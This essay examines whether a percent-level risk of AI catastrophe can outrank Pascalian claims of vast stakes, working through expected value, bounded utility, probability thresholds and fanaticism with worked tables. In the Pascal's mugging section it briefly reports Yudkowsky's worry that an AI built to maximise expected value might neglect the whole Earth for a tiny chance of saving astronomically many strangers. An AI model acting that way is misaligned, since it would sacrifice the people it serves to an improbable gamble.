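# Is catastrophic AI risk probable enough to outrank claims of supernatural stakes?

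## What is being compared, and why is the ranking in doubt?

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, caused by artificial intelligence. People who want more work on preventing one often argue that because everyone's life is at stake, even a modest probability justifies a large effort. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal used a similar argument, based on the size of the stakes, to recommend belief in God. Since 2007, philosophers have puzzled over a version in which a stranger claims magical powers.

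These older cases have larger stakes than AI, which is awkward for anyone who worries about AI because of its stakes. A supernatural-scale claim is a claim of vast or infinite stakes that rests on supernatural or otherwise unexplained powers. If we should decide what to do by multiplying probability by stakes, such claims seem to outrank AI and every other ordinary danger. Most people feel sure that this ranking is wrong, but it is harder to say why.

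### Credence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Credences bear on decisions through expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a traveller has bought a non-refundable €400 ticket and thinks there is a 5% chance that illness will keep her at home. Insurance costs €15. Without it, her expected loss is 0.05 × €400 = €20. With it, she loses €15 whatever happens. Insurance is the better choice by €5, even though she will most likely never claim.

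The standard rule of decision theory, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, is that a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected value. Philosophers usually write "expected utility", where utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. The rule has no lower limit on probabilities and no upper limit on values, which hardly matters for a decision like buying travel insurance.

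### Pascal's wager

Pascal's wager is the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. It comes from the unfinished notes that became his *Pensées* (1670). Pascal held that reason could not settle whether God exists, so he asked which way a person should bet instead of trying to prove God's existence, as earlier thinkers had.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
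|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The letters f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values, such as the worth of a life spent at prayers or of one spent at parties. If p is the person's credence that God exists, the expected values are:

- Wager for God: ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞
- Wager against God: f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite

Pascal began by supposing even odds, but any value of p above zero gives the same answer, even one in a trillion. A threat of hell strengthens the case by making the lower left cell worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* includes a version of the table with infinite punishment in that cell. Scholars disagree about whether Pascal himself meant the punishment to be infinite.

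A strict atheist with a credence of exactly zero escapes Pascal's argument, because infinity times zero counts as zero in this arithmetic. Others reply that a rival god might punish the same belief. The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek raise a more technical objection about infinity. Suppose a person tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as outright belief. So does ignoring Pascal and going out for a hamburger, given some small chance of ending up a believer anyway. Every action therefore ties, and the rule gives no reason to prefer belief.

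One might hope, then, that infinity was the whole trouble, and that finite stakes would behave.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gave a reason to doubt the ranking in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The stranger's number has one more arrow but is still finite.

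Yudkowsky argued that although a larger threat is harder to believe, its probability may not fall fast enough to offset its size. In Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis starts with a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the probability, but a few extra bits can be enough to describe a vastly larger number, since 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a handful of symbols to write. Yudkowsky wrote that if you multiplied 3↑↑↑↑3 by a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long and then a 1, the result would still be pretty much 3↑↑↑↑3.

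Several readers replied that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as refusing, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky had already answered this in the post. Unless they cancel exactly, the remaining difference, multiplied by such a large number, outweighs everything else. He said he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than hand over the five dollars, but admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. Part of his worry was that, while a person would laugh the mugger off, an AI built to follow the rule might neglect the whole Earth for a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 strangers.

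*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), recasts the problem as a dialogue with smaller numbers and a promise in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000, and declines. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal declines again, because he doubts that the man has the 20,000 livres he would need. So far, declining is both sensible and the choice with the higher expected value, because Pascal finds the promise less believable as it grows.

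Then the mugger announces that he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can supply any finite amount of happy life. Pascal's credence that he has this power and will use it as promised is 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10¹⁶ happy days would only break even. The mugger offers 10¹⁸:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal values every additional happy day equally and is not averse to risk, so he can find no flaw in the mathematics. He wonders aloud whether he is confused about infinity. The mugger says that his own powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

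The mugger can trap anyone who maximises expected value. Once she names a credence p above zero, and the payment costs her c, the mugger need only promise more than c/p. She can refuse if her credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, so that their product never exceeds c. Her credence has a reason to fall when the promise is of money, since fortunes run out, but it is hard to see why a magical being who can create 10¹⁸ happy days should be ten times less likely to manage 10¹⁹. She could instead deny that value grows without limit, which lets her keep maximising expected value but changes what she cares about. Or she could disregard probabilities below some threshold, which means she no longer strictly maximises expected value.

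The problem also arises without magic. In a later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint, and his case rests on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute but realistic chance that an everyday act will affect it. This makes the puzzle much closer to the arguments people actually make about AI.

### Three claims, one multiplication

The figures below are stipulated to make the arithmetic easy. A woman has a credence of 1% in an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. A stranger with supposed magical powers promises to save 10⁴⁰ lives, and her credence that he will do so is 10⁻²⁰. She also has some credence that unbelievers go to an eternal hell, which she cannot put a number on but will not set at zero.

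| Claim | Credence | Stakes | Credence × stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01 | 8 × 10⁹ lives | 8 × 10⁷ lives |
| Stranger's promise | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ lives | 10²⁰ lives |
| Eternal hell | unknown, above 0 | infinite | infinite |

AI comes last, with 80 million expected deaths. The stranger's product is more than a trillion times larger. Better evidence about AI would not change the ranking, because even a certain catastrophe would raise the figure only to 8 billion, still some ten billion times too small. Counting future generations narrows the gap, and with 10²² lives at stake the 1% risk would equal the stranger's product, but he could then name a bigger number. To put AI ahead of the stranger on the original figures, she would have to lower her credence in the stranger's claim below 8 × 10⁻³³, and no finite number of expected deaths would put AI ahead of hell.

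In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) used the same multiplication to explain why he had joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He was unsure how worried to be, but wrote that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, that would save over eight million lives in expectation and would surely be worth doing. His 0.1% is a reduction in the risk, while the 1% in the table is the risk itself and doesn't show how much of that risk anyone can remove.

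### What "outrank" can mean

Asking whether AI risk outranks the other claims involves at least three questions, and people who disagree about AI are often answering different ones.

"Outrank" may mean "is more probable". On the stipulated credences, an AI catastrophe is eighteen orders of magnitude more probable than the stranger's claim. Whether it is more probable than hell depends on a person's religious beliefs. Disputes over the evidence from AI systems, the reliability of expert surveys, and what makes a small probability credible are all about ranking in this sense.

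"Outrank" may mean "have a higher expected value", which for a danger includes the loss that could be averted. In this sense AI comes last, for the reasons in the table. Arguments about whether stakes can be infinite, or whether the lives of future people should count in full, concern this sense. The charge that anyone who trusts surveys about AI must also trust them about religion begins as a point about probability, but it would matter little if hell did not carry infinite stakes.

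"Outrank" may instead mean "has a stronger claim on action", so that whichever ranks higher is what a person should spend her money or working life on. Such a claim need not follow from higher expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "rationality requires you to wager for God" and "you should wager for God" as separate conclusions, because a moral norm might forbid what the calculation favours. The nineteenth-century mathematician William Clifford, for example, thought that believing on insufficient evidence harms society by spreading credulity. Yudkowsky wondered whether his refusal to pay came from an instinct against being exploited by arguments that "anyone could make". Disputes over thresholds for small probabilities, and over whether a given person's efforts would change the outcome at all, also concern the step from expected value to action.

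### The charge and the reply

Critics of AI risk often say that the argument for it is just Pascal's wager. The writer Cory Doctorow made this comparison on his blog Pluralistic, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), after a public discussion in Montreal with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow also asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" He wrote that the world has spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI, and that no sum would ever force believers to admit that there is no god in the machine.

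Doctorow's comparison to Pascal's wager doesn't quite answer Bengio, because the trillions were spent on building AI and Bengio was asking for safeguards. The comparison also depends on Doctorow's separate claim that current techniques will not lead to intelligence. If he is right about that, the probability of catastrophe is very low and the comparison is fair, but the comparison itself doesn't show that he is right.

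*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire, makes a more careful version of the complaint. It argues that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable once extinction enters a calculation, yet the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. Its example is from 1942, when physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and the test went ahead three years later. Someone who worries about AI can accept this demand for evidence about probability.

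The philosopher Derek Leben went further in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) and deliberately built the Pascalian argument. If the destruction of humanity is an infinite loss, and AI has a plausible chance of causing it, then the risk outweighs any finite benefit. But humanity might also die out because it had no superintelligent AI to save it from some other threat. Leben thinks this is plausible too, and concludes that the two infinite losses cancel, so only AI's ordinary benefits count. This is doubtful, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. With finite stakes, a 10% chance of doom from building AI would not cancel a 1% chance from not building it, and treating the losses as infinite discards this difference in probability, which is needed to make a decision.

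Ozy Brennan, who writes the newsletter Thing of Things, rejects the comparison in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* (2026) because the probabilities that people in AI safety give for catastrophe are not tiny. When Brennan asked them how likely they thought human extinction was within the next decade, they said 10%, 20%, 50%, and occasionally 99%. Nobody said one in a sextillion and then appealed to the septillions of people who might live in the future. Brennan thinks the high figures are far too high and suspects some groupthink, but when pressed would say "maybe 1%". That is still an ordinary probability, roughly the share of people in the United States who are in prison, or the chance that someone has coeliac disease. Developers of malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries would find it absurd to be asked whether their work might kill everyone.

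Brennan shows that the credences people report are ordinary in size, which answers anyone who assumed they were minute. This doesn't show that the credences are well founded, and people who chose to work on AI safety are likely to be more worried than most. One reader, who also works in the field, suggested a better form of the criticism, which is that the risk may be substantial but a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small.

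Yudkowsky (2009) made a similar complaint earlier, in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He argued that when someone mentions a large payoff, such as the extra centuries of life that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) might bring, listeners notice that the argument would work even if the probability were tiny. They then conclude that the probability is tiny and stop thinking about it. He thought the flaw in Pascal's wager was the minute probability of the Christian God, together with equally minute probabilities of other gods who would punish the same belief, rather than the size of the prize. According to a later comment, Pascal's wager "is defined by low probabilities not by large payoffs". A sensible reply in the same thread is that a finite wager works only if the probability is high enough, so an inflated probability can mislead people into accepting a bad one.

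Yudkowsky's logic is right. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives is alarming even without astronomical stakes. But someone who accepts everything he and Brennan say about that 1% still faces the table, in which the stranger's promise is worth a trillion times more. Brennan leaves the stranger out because people reason badly about chances of one in a billion, and at one in a sextillion they would have to weigh countless other bizarre possibilities as well. If so, no one should multiply by 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying by 1% is still reasonable, so the method must become unreliable somewhere between those two probabilities.

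## How improbable must a claim be before its stakes stop counting?

A decision rule can rank a 1% risk of AI catastrophe above the stranger's promise only if it departs from plain expected value. It can cap value, so that 10⁴⁰ lives are worth far less than 10⁴⁰ times one life, or it can ignore very small probabilities.

### Bounded utility

Utility is bounded if no outcome, however good or bad, can count for more than some fixed amount. Suppose the woman in the running example sets her ceiling at the worth of a trillion lives, and values n lives at

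u(n) = n ÷ (1 + n/10¹²)

This formula barely changes small numbers, so 8 billion lives count as about 7.9 billion. But 10⁴⁰ lives, or any larger number, count as just under a trillion.

- AI catastrophe: 0.01 × 7.9 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.9 × 10⁷
- Stranger's promise: 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹² = 10⁻⁸

The stranger can add as many zeros as he likes, and his offer will never be worth more than a hundred-millionth of a life.

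The philosopher Petra Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory typically require bounded utilities anyway, but that a very high ceiling can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. Fanaticism is the view that any non-zero chance of a good, however tiny, is better than a sure good if the uncertain good is large enough. In the example, the stranger's claim comes out ahead again if the ceiling is above about 8 × 10²⁷ lives.

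It is harder to say why there should be a ceiling at all. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023) allow that extra years might add less and less value to one person's life, though they are sceptical even of that. They find such diminishing value less plausible for other goods, and note that additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad. With a ceiling of a trillion lives, the ten-trillionth life saved counts for less than a hundredth of the first, which would be hard to justify to the person whose life it is.

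A ceiling also produces strange choices at ordinary odds. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the outcome depends on a coin toss. Option A gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years come close enough to the ceiling, A is better, because avoiding the extra second of misery outweighs multiplying the happy years by 10⁷⁰.

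A ceiling on utility also doesn't stop improbable claims from driving decisions. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. Helping everyone alive adds almost nothing if the past was good, because the world is already near the ceiling, but there is plenty of room for improvement if the conspiracy theory is true. Someone with bounded utility may therefore prefer a policy that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true, and nobody otherwise, to one that helps everybody in the far likelier case that it is false.

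Ordinary caution about risk can't replace a ceiling on utility. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, the best-known account of risk aversion outside expected utility, a chance p of a prize y is worth r(p) × u(y), where the function r shrinks the weight of unlikely gains. As long as r(p) is above zero and the utility u has no limit, a big enough prize still outweighs the alternatives.

### Ignoring small probabilities

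The other repair, small-probability discounting, is about three centuries old. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in a letter that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected". The puzzle that made the idea popular was the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are

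½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Yet the player has a ¾ chance of winning no more than $4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calls it absurd to claim that a rational person should pay millions to play.

The French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. According to the blog post *st petersburg paradox* (2017), he noted that after 29 tosses the prize in the St. Petersburg game would equal perhaps all the money in France. His contemporary d'Alembert thought that no reasonable man would prefer a 1% chance of 99,000 coins to a 99% chance of 1,000, though both have an expected value of 990. D'Alembert's example shows how easily a dislike of long odds can extend to probabilities that nobody should ignore, such as a 1% chance that everyone dies, which is the kind of risk at issue with AI.

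Bradley Monton defends the modern version in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He would treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, because in some situations people who maximise expected utility will very likely end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". In the simplest form that Kosonen describes, a person assumes that outcomes with probabilities below a threshold will not happen, then maximises expected utility as usual. With any threshold between 10⁻²⁰ and 1%, the stranger's promise is worth nothing and the AI catastrophe still counts as 80 million expected deaths.

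Part of Monton's case is that we only live once. Maximising expected value works out on average over enough repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a fanatical gamble that many times. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, replies that this matters less in morality, because countless people make separate choices that together decide how well the world goes. At a probability of 10⁻²⁰, that reply works only if there are a great many people. If all 8 billion of us took one such gamble every day for a century, the chance that even one would succeed would be about 3 in a million. Wilkinson does think the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, which would be enough, but a person may reasonably want a reason to take the gamble that doesn't depend on this.

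The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers another argument for a threshold. People have limited time and computing power, he argues, so no sensible rule can demand infinite precision about probabilities. Since everyone may ignore outcomes with probability zero, everyone should also be free to ignore outcomes within some small margin ε of zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs a margin too. If we may ignore anything below ε, the same reasoning lets us ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on up to certainty. This seems to answer Smith's argument, though someone could still adopt a threshold for other reasons.

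The simple form of discounting also fails when every outcome is below the threshold, as Beckstead and Thomas point out. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of a very large number of slightly different decades, each extremely improbable, and a person who ignored them all would be indifferent to the offer. Their alternative, tail discounting, sorts a gamble's outcomes from worst to best. It ignores an outcome only if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold, and even then the outcome can break ties.

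The repaired rule still changes abruptly at the threshold. Under this rule, if the probability of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, that prospect is no better than one of creating a single life with a probability very slightly above it.

Another version has no numerical threshold. In what Kosonen calls knowledge-based discounting, a person first sets aside whatever she knows will not happen. If the woman knows that the stranger is lying, she can ignore his promise, but she must still consider the risk from AI because she does not know that AI will be safe. This matches how most people would explain their refusal to pay, but the results depend entirely on what counts as knowing.

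### Is one in a million too small?

Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests that "Pascal's mugging" is no objection to acting on a probability of 1 in a million or higher, a threshold he means to be very conservative. Lewis, who works on existential risk, had heard people say that working on a risk they put at only 1 in 1,000 must mean falling for Pascal's wager. He thinks that 10⁻² is definitely not a Pascalian probability and that 10⁻¹⁰ reasonably is. His evidence for the threshold is that people routinely guard against dangers this improbable and regard doing so as ordinary prudence.

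| Event | Lewis's estimate |
|---|---|
| Engine failure on a typical airline flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Fatal crash caused by engine failure | at most 1 in 1 million flights |
| One vote deciding an election with n voters | 1/n to 10/n |
| Asteroid impact of the "planet killer" size | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million per century |

Pilots rehearse engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off, even though airliners can land on one engine. Any single rehearsal must have only a tiny chance of preventing a crash, but nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Voting can be defended by counting the benefit to everyone. The private benefit of deciding an election may be worth only cents, but multiplied by the population it can reach thousands of dollars. In an election with more than 10 million voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is below 1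 in a million even on the most generous estimate, so a person who dismisses such small chances can't defend voting in this way.

Some of these examples are weaker than they look. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make a similar argument using seatbelts and helmets. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people wear seatbelts to reduce their overall risk, not the risk of one trip, so the habit does not show that they would make arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of something very large. The same applies to airlines, since a 1 in a million risk of a crash per flight means several crashes over several million flights. Asteroids are a better example for Lewis. At 1 in a million per century, the risk takes 10,000 centuries to add up to about 1%, yet most people are still glad that someone watches for them.

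Lewis's line answers one objection to AI risk, but it doesn't imply that anyone should ignore the stranger, as a discounting threshold would. Lewis says only that "maybe something different is called for" at a probability like 10⁻⁶⁰. He also concedes that some everyday precautions may be excessive, but he thinks that would be because their costs exceed their expected benefits, and that a small probability isn't a separate reason to reject them.

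### Slicing a risk

Lewis himself raises a problem for any such line. He estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury, based on roughly 2,000 injuries a year, 70 million people crossing once a day, and a guess that not looking makes injury 100 times likelier. Someone who followed Buffon would ignore this risk at every crossing, and after 80 years of crossing daily without looking, she would have had about a one in five chance of serious injury.

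If the threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in a million, the pedestrian would look both ways, but only because we counted the risk per crossing. If we divide each crossing into ten strides, each stride has a risk of 0.8 in a million, which is below the threshold, so she can ignore them all.

AI risk can be divided up in the same way. A 1% chance of catastrophe over a century is about 1 in 10,000 per year, which is Buffon's threshold, and about 1 in 3.6 million per day, which is below Lewis's, though the danger is the same. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any theory that ignores improbable states must depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Tail discounting handles a single gamble with many similar outcomes, but it provides no rule for choosing whether to evaluate a day, a year or a lifetime.

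Lewis proposes a looser threshold, under which a risk escapes the Pascalian objection if its probability reaches 1 in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. AI risk, at 1% per century, passes easily. The stranger's claim is harder to get over the threshold, since it would take 10¹⁴ independent strangers, each given a credence of 10⁻²⁰, to raise the chance that one of them is honest to 1 in a million. "Reasonable" is vague, but the two cases are so far apart that the vagueness hardly matters here.

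A rule for ignoring small probabilities may be impossible to make exact. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure either still leads to fanaticism or produces circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

### The devil's 46,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas give an argument that applies to every rule, not only to thresholds. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999. She accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the remaining probability by 0.1%.

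| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | just under 1 in 1 million |
| 46,029 | 10⁴⁶⁰²⁹ | just under 10⁻²⁰ |

Each trade looks excellent, but after about 46,000 trades the woman's chance of living is as low as the chance that the stranger will keep his promise, and she dies that night.

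The general argument assumes that a small cut in probability can always be made up for by a large enough increase in the prize, even if a tenfold increase is not always enough. Then, for any certain prize, there is a better ticket with a slightly lower probability, a better one than that, and so on until the probability is as close to zero as we like. If betterness is transitive, so that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last ticket is better than the certain prize. This is fanaticism, or very nearly so, and Beckstead and Thomas call it "recklessness".

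There are three ways to respond. We can accept fanaticism. We can hold that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny cut in its probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call "timidity". Or we can give up transitivity and say that every trade is an improvement even though the final ticket is worse than the first. A woman who thought this would have reason to pay the devil a fee to get her first ticket back, and then she would see all his trades as improvements again.

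Bounded utility and discounting are both timid, but they lead the woman to stop trading at very different points. If she values years by the formula given earlier, with a ceiling of a trillion years, she takes fifteen trades and turns down the sixteenth. She then has a 98.5% chance of 10¹⁵ happy years, which seems wise. If she instead values every year equally and ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, she continues to trade 9,205 and will almost certainly die. Discounting protects her from the stranger because his offer falls below her threshold, but it doesn't protect her from a devil who keeps the probabilities just above it.

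Beckstead and Thomas also give a reason to dislike timidity in general. Suppose a timid person thinks that creating n lives with probability p + q is no worse than creating n + N lives with probability p, even though N is a trillion times n and q is a trillionth of p. Now suppose that, whatever she does, there is a probability p that n of these lives will exist in another galaxy. She is then choosing only between creating n lives with probability q and creating N lives with probability p. The second option offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, yet because of lives that may exist in a galaxy she can't affect, she must deny that it is better.

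### Can fanaticism be right?

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be plentiful in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson prefers it even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He says he finds this counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust intuition here because people are bad at judging small probabilities. Jurors in one study were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another study, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

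These studies are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a 1% risk from AI, but a weaker reason to pay the stranger. Experience can expose the mistake of neglecting a 1% risk, because the loss happens about one time in a hundred, whereas nobody has a record of outcomes at a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

Wilkinson's most striking argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley. It relies on stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The argument involves a person who rejects fanaticism and so prefers a small sure good to a tiny chance of a vast one. She cares about the total value of the world, past and future, and is very uncertain how much happiness and suffering the Indus Valley civilisation contained.

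If her uncertainty is wide enough, with heavy tails in both directions, adding a small but certain good barely changes the odds that total value will reach any given level. A tiny chance of a vast good raises those odds more at every level that matters, so the risky option is better by stochastic dominance. But if she spent years on archaeology and learned the truth about the Indus Valley, her uncertainty would be gone and she would prefer the certain good again, whatever she had discovered. She must choose the gamble today while knowing that any discovery would make her reject it. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

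The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell examined this argument and the one about distant galaxies in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). He found that the general principles behind the arguments conflict with the view the arguments are meant to support.

The galaxy argument draws on separability, the principle that events we cannot affect should make no difference to which option is better. Russell tests it with a St. Petersburg game that pays in happy lives, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A slightly worse game pays 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities. By separability, playing the better game both here and in a distant galaxy must beat playing the worse game in both places. But an extra coin can link the two worse games. On heads, the one here pays one life and the distant one pays one less than twice the better game's result. On tails, they swap. Each worse game keeps its original payoffs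 and probabilities, yet together they always pay twice the better game's result, just as two copies of the better game do. The better pair is then both superior to the worse pair and equal to it, a contradiction. Russell considers this a serious problem for separability, unless it somehow matters which galaxy the happy lives are in.

The Indus Valley argument depends on a different principle, which Russell calls negative reflection. It says that if A would be no better than B whatever you learned, then A is no better than B now. Suppose there are two independent St. Petersburg games, identical except that one yields an extra life in every case. The improved game is better by stochastic dominance. But a fanatic ranks an unplayed St. Petersburg game above any finite prize, so whatever the improved game turns out to yield, she would rather have the ordinary game, still unplayed. By negative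 reflection, the improved game is therefore no better. This is another contradiction, so stochastic dominance and negative reflection together imply that fanaticism is false.

Kosonen turns this into a way to take the fanatic's money. Once the improved game has paid out, the fanatic will pay $100 to exchange her winnings for the ordinary game. She can foresee this, so she will pay $50 beforehand to make the exchange impossible, even though she could have kept her winnings for nothing.

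Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. His objections don't rule out restricted versions of the same principles, which still support it. Separability, for instance, causes no contradiction if it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, but he sees no reason to believe the restricted principle that wouldn't also support the full one. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that fully general opposition to fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: preferences should not run in circles, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be better or worse.

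These results weaken the argument that we should accept fanaticism merely because its alternatives are strange, since fanaticism is strange in the same way. But they don't refute fanaticism. Russell's contradictions require games with infinitely many possible prizes, and it is debatable how much we can learn from such games about a finite promise like the stranger's.

### Where each rule puts AI

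If we assign a credence of 10⁻²⁰ to the stranger's promise of 10⁴⁰ lives, we can work out how improbable an AI catastrophe would have to be before it no longer outranked that promise.

| Rule | Is AI at 1% ahead? | AI falls behind or ties below | What the rule costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | No | Behind even at certainty | Fanaticism |
| Bounded utility, ceiling of 10¹² lives | Yes | about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Later lives count for less, and distant events change what is best |
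| Bounded utility, ceiling of 10²⁸ lives | No | 1.25% | The same, with the stranger still ahead |
| Discounting below 1 in 1 million | Yes | 1 in 1 million | A cliff at the threshold, and slicing |
| Discounting below 1 in 10,000 | Yes | 1 in 10,000 | The same, with many everyday precautions also lost |

Under simple discounting, an AI catastrophe below the threshold ties with the stranger at zero. Under tail discounting the tie-breaker applies, and he wins.

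The choice between bounded utility and discounting matters less for AI than the disagreement between their defenders would lead you to expect. A person who puts the risk at 1%, or even at 1 in 1,000, can rank it above the stranger's claim using either discounting threshold or a ceiling of a trillion lives. At 1 in 100,000, the ranking under discounting depends on whether they use Buffon's threshold or Lewis's. Below 1 in a million, only a fairly low ceiling on value still ranks AI risk above the stranger's claim.

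A ceiling seems the better of the two repairs. It gives a sensible answer in the devil's case, never makes a risk suddenly stop counting because its probability fell slightly, and doesn't require deciding whether to count risks by the day or by the century. But it implies that the ten-trillionth life matters less than the first, which many people will reject. They can use a threshold instead, applied to whole risks rather than slices of them, and accept that it will be arbitrary for risks close to it.

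Either way, much depends on the initial credence. If the woman had given the stranger's claim a credence of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻²⁰, it would clear Lewis's line, and under a threshold of 1 in a million it would still count for 10³⁵ expected lives. She has never met a magical benefactor, and it is not obvious what would make one figure more accurate than the other.

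## What separates a credible small probability from an invented one?

Several writers have looked for ways to judge a small probability itself, before anyone multiplies it by the stakes.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to doubt very large promises. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, he suggested that what happens to a vast number of people is unlikely to depend on what one random person claims to be able to do. If 10⁴⁰ people exist, only a handful can have sole control over the fate of the rest, so someone who knows nothing yet about her own position should put her chance of being one of them at roughly 1 in 10⁴⁰. More generally, the prior probability (the probability before any specific evidence) of having control over the fate of N people falls roughly as 1/N.

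Yudkowsky named this a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). If the mugger promises ten times as many lives, the prior falls by a factor of ten, so the expected number of lives saved stays at about one. One life for five dollars would still be a bargain, so Yudkowsky also keeps Solomonoff induction's penalty on complex hypotheses. Without that second penalty, the expected lives would also sum to infinity, because there are infinitely many possible promises and each contributes about one.

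The penalty applies to a person's position to prevent an event, and doesn't make the event itself less likely just because it would be terrible. Yudkowsky's example was the wartime calculation about igniting the atmosphere. The physicists couldn't have skipped it by pointing to the number of people who would die. Similarly, the penalty affects the probability that a particular person is the one who can stop an asteroid, but not the probability that the asteroid will strike.

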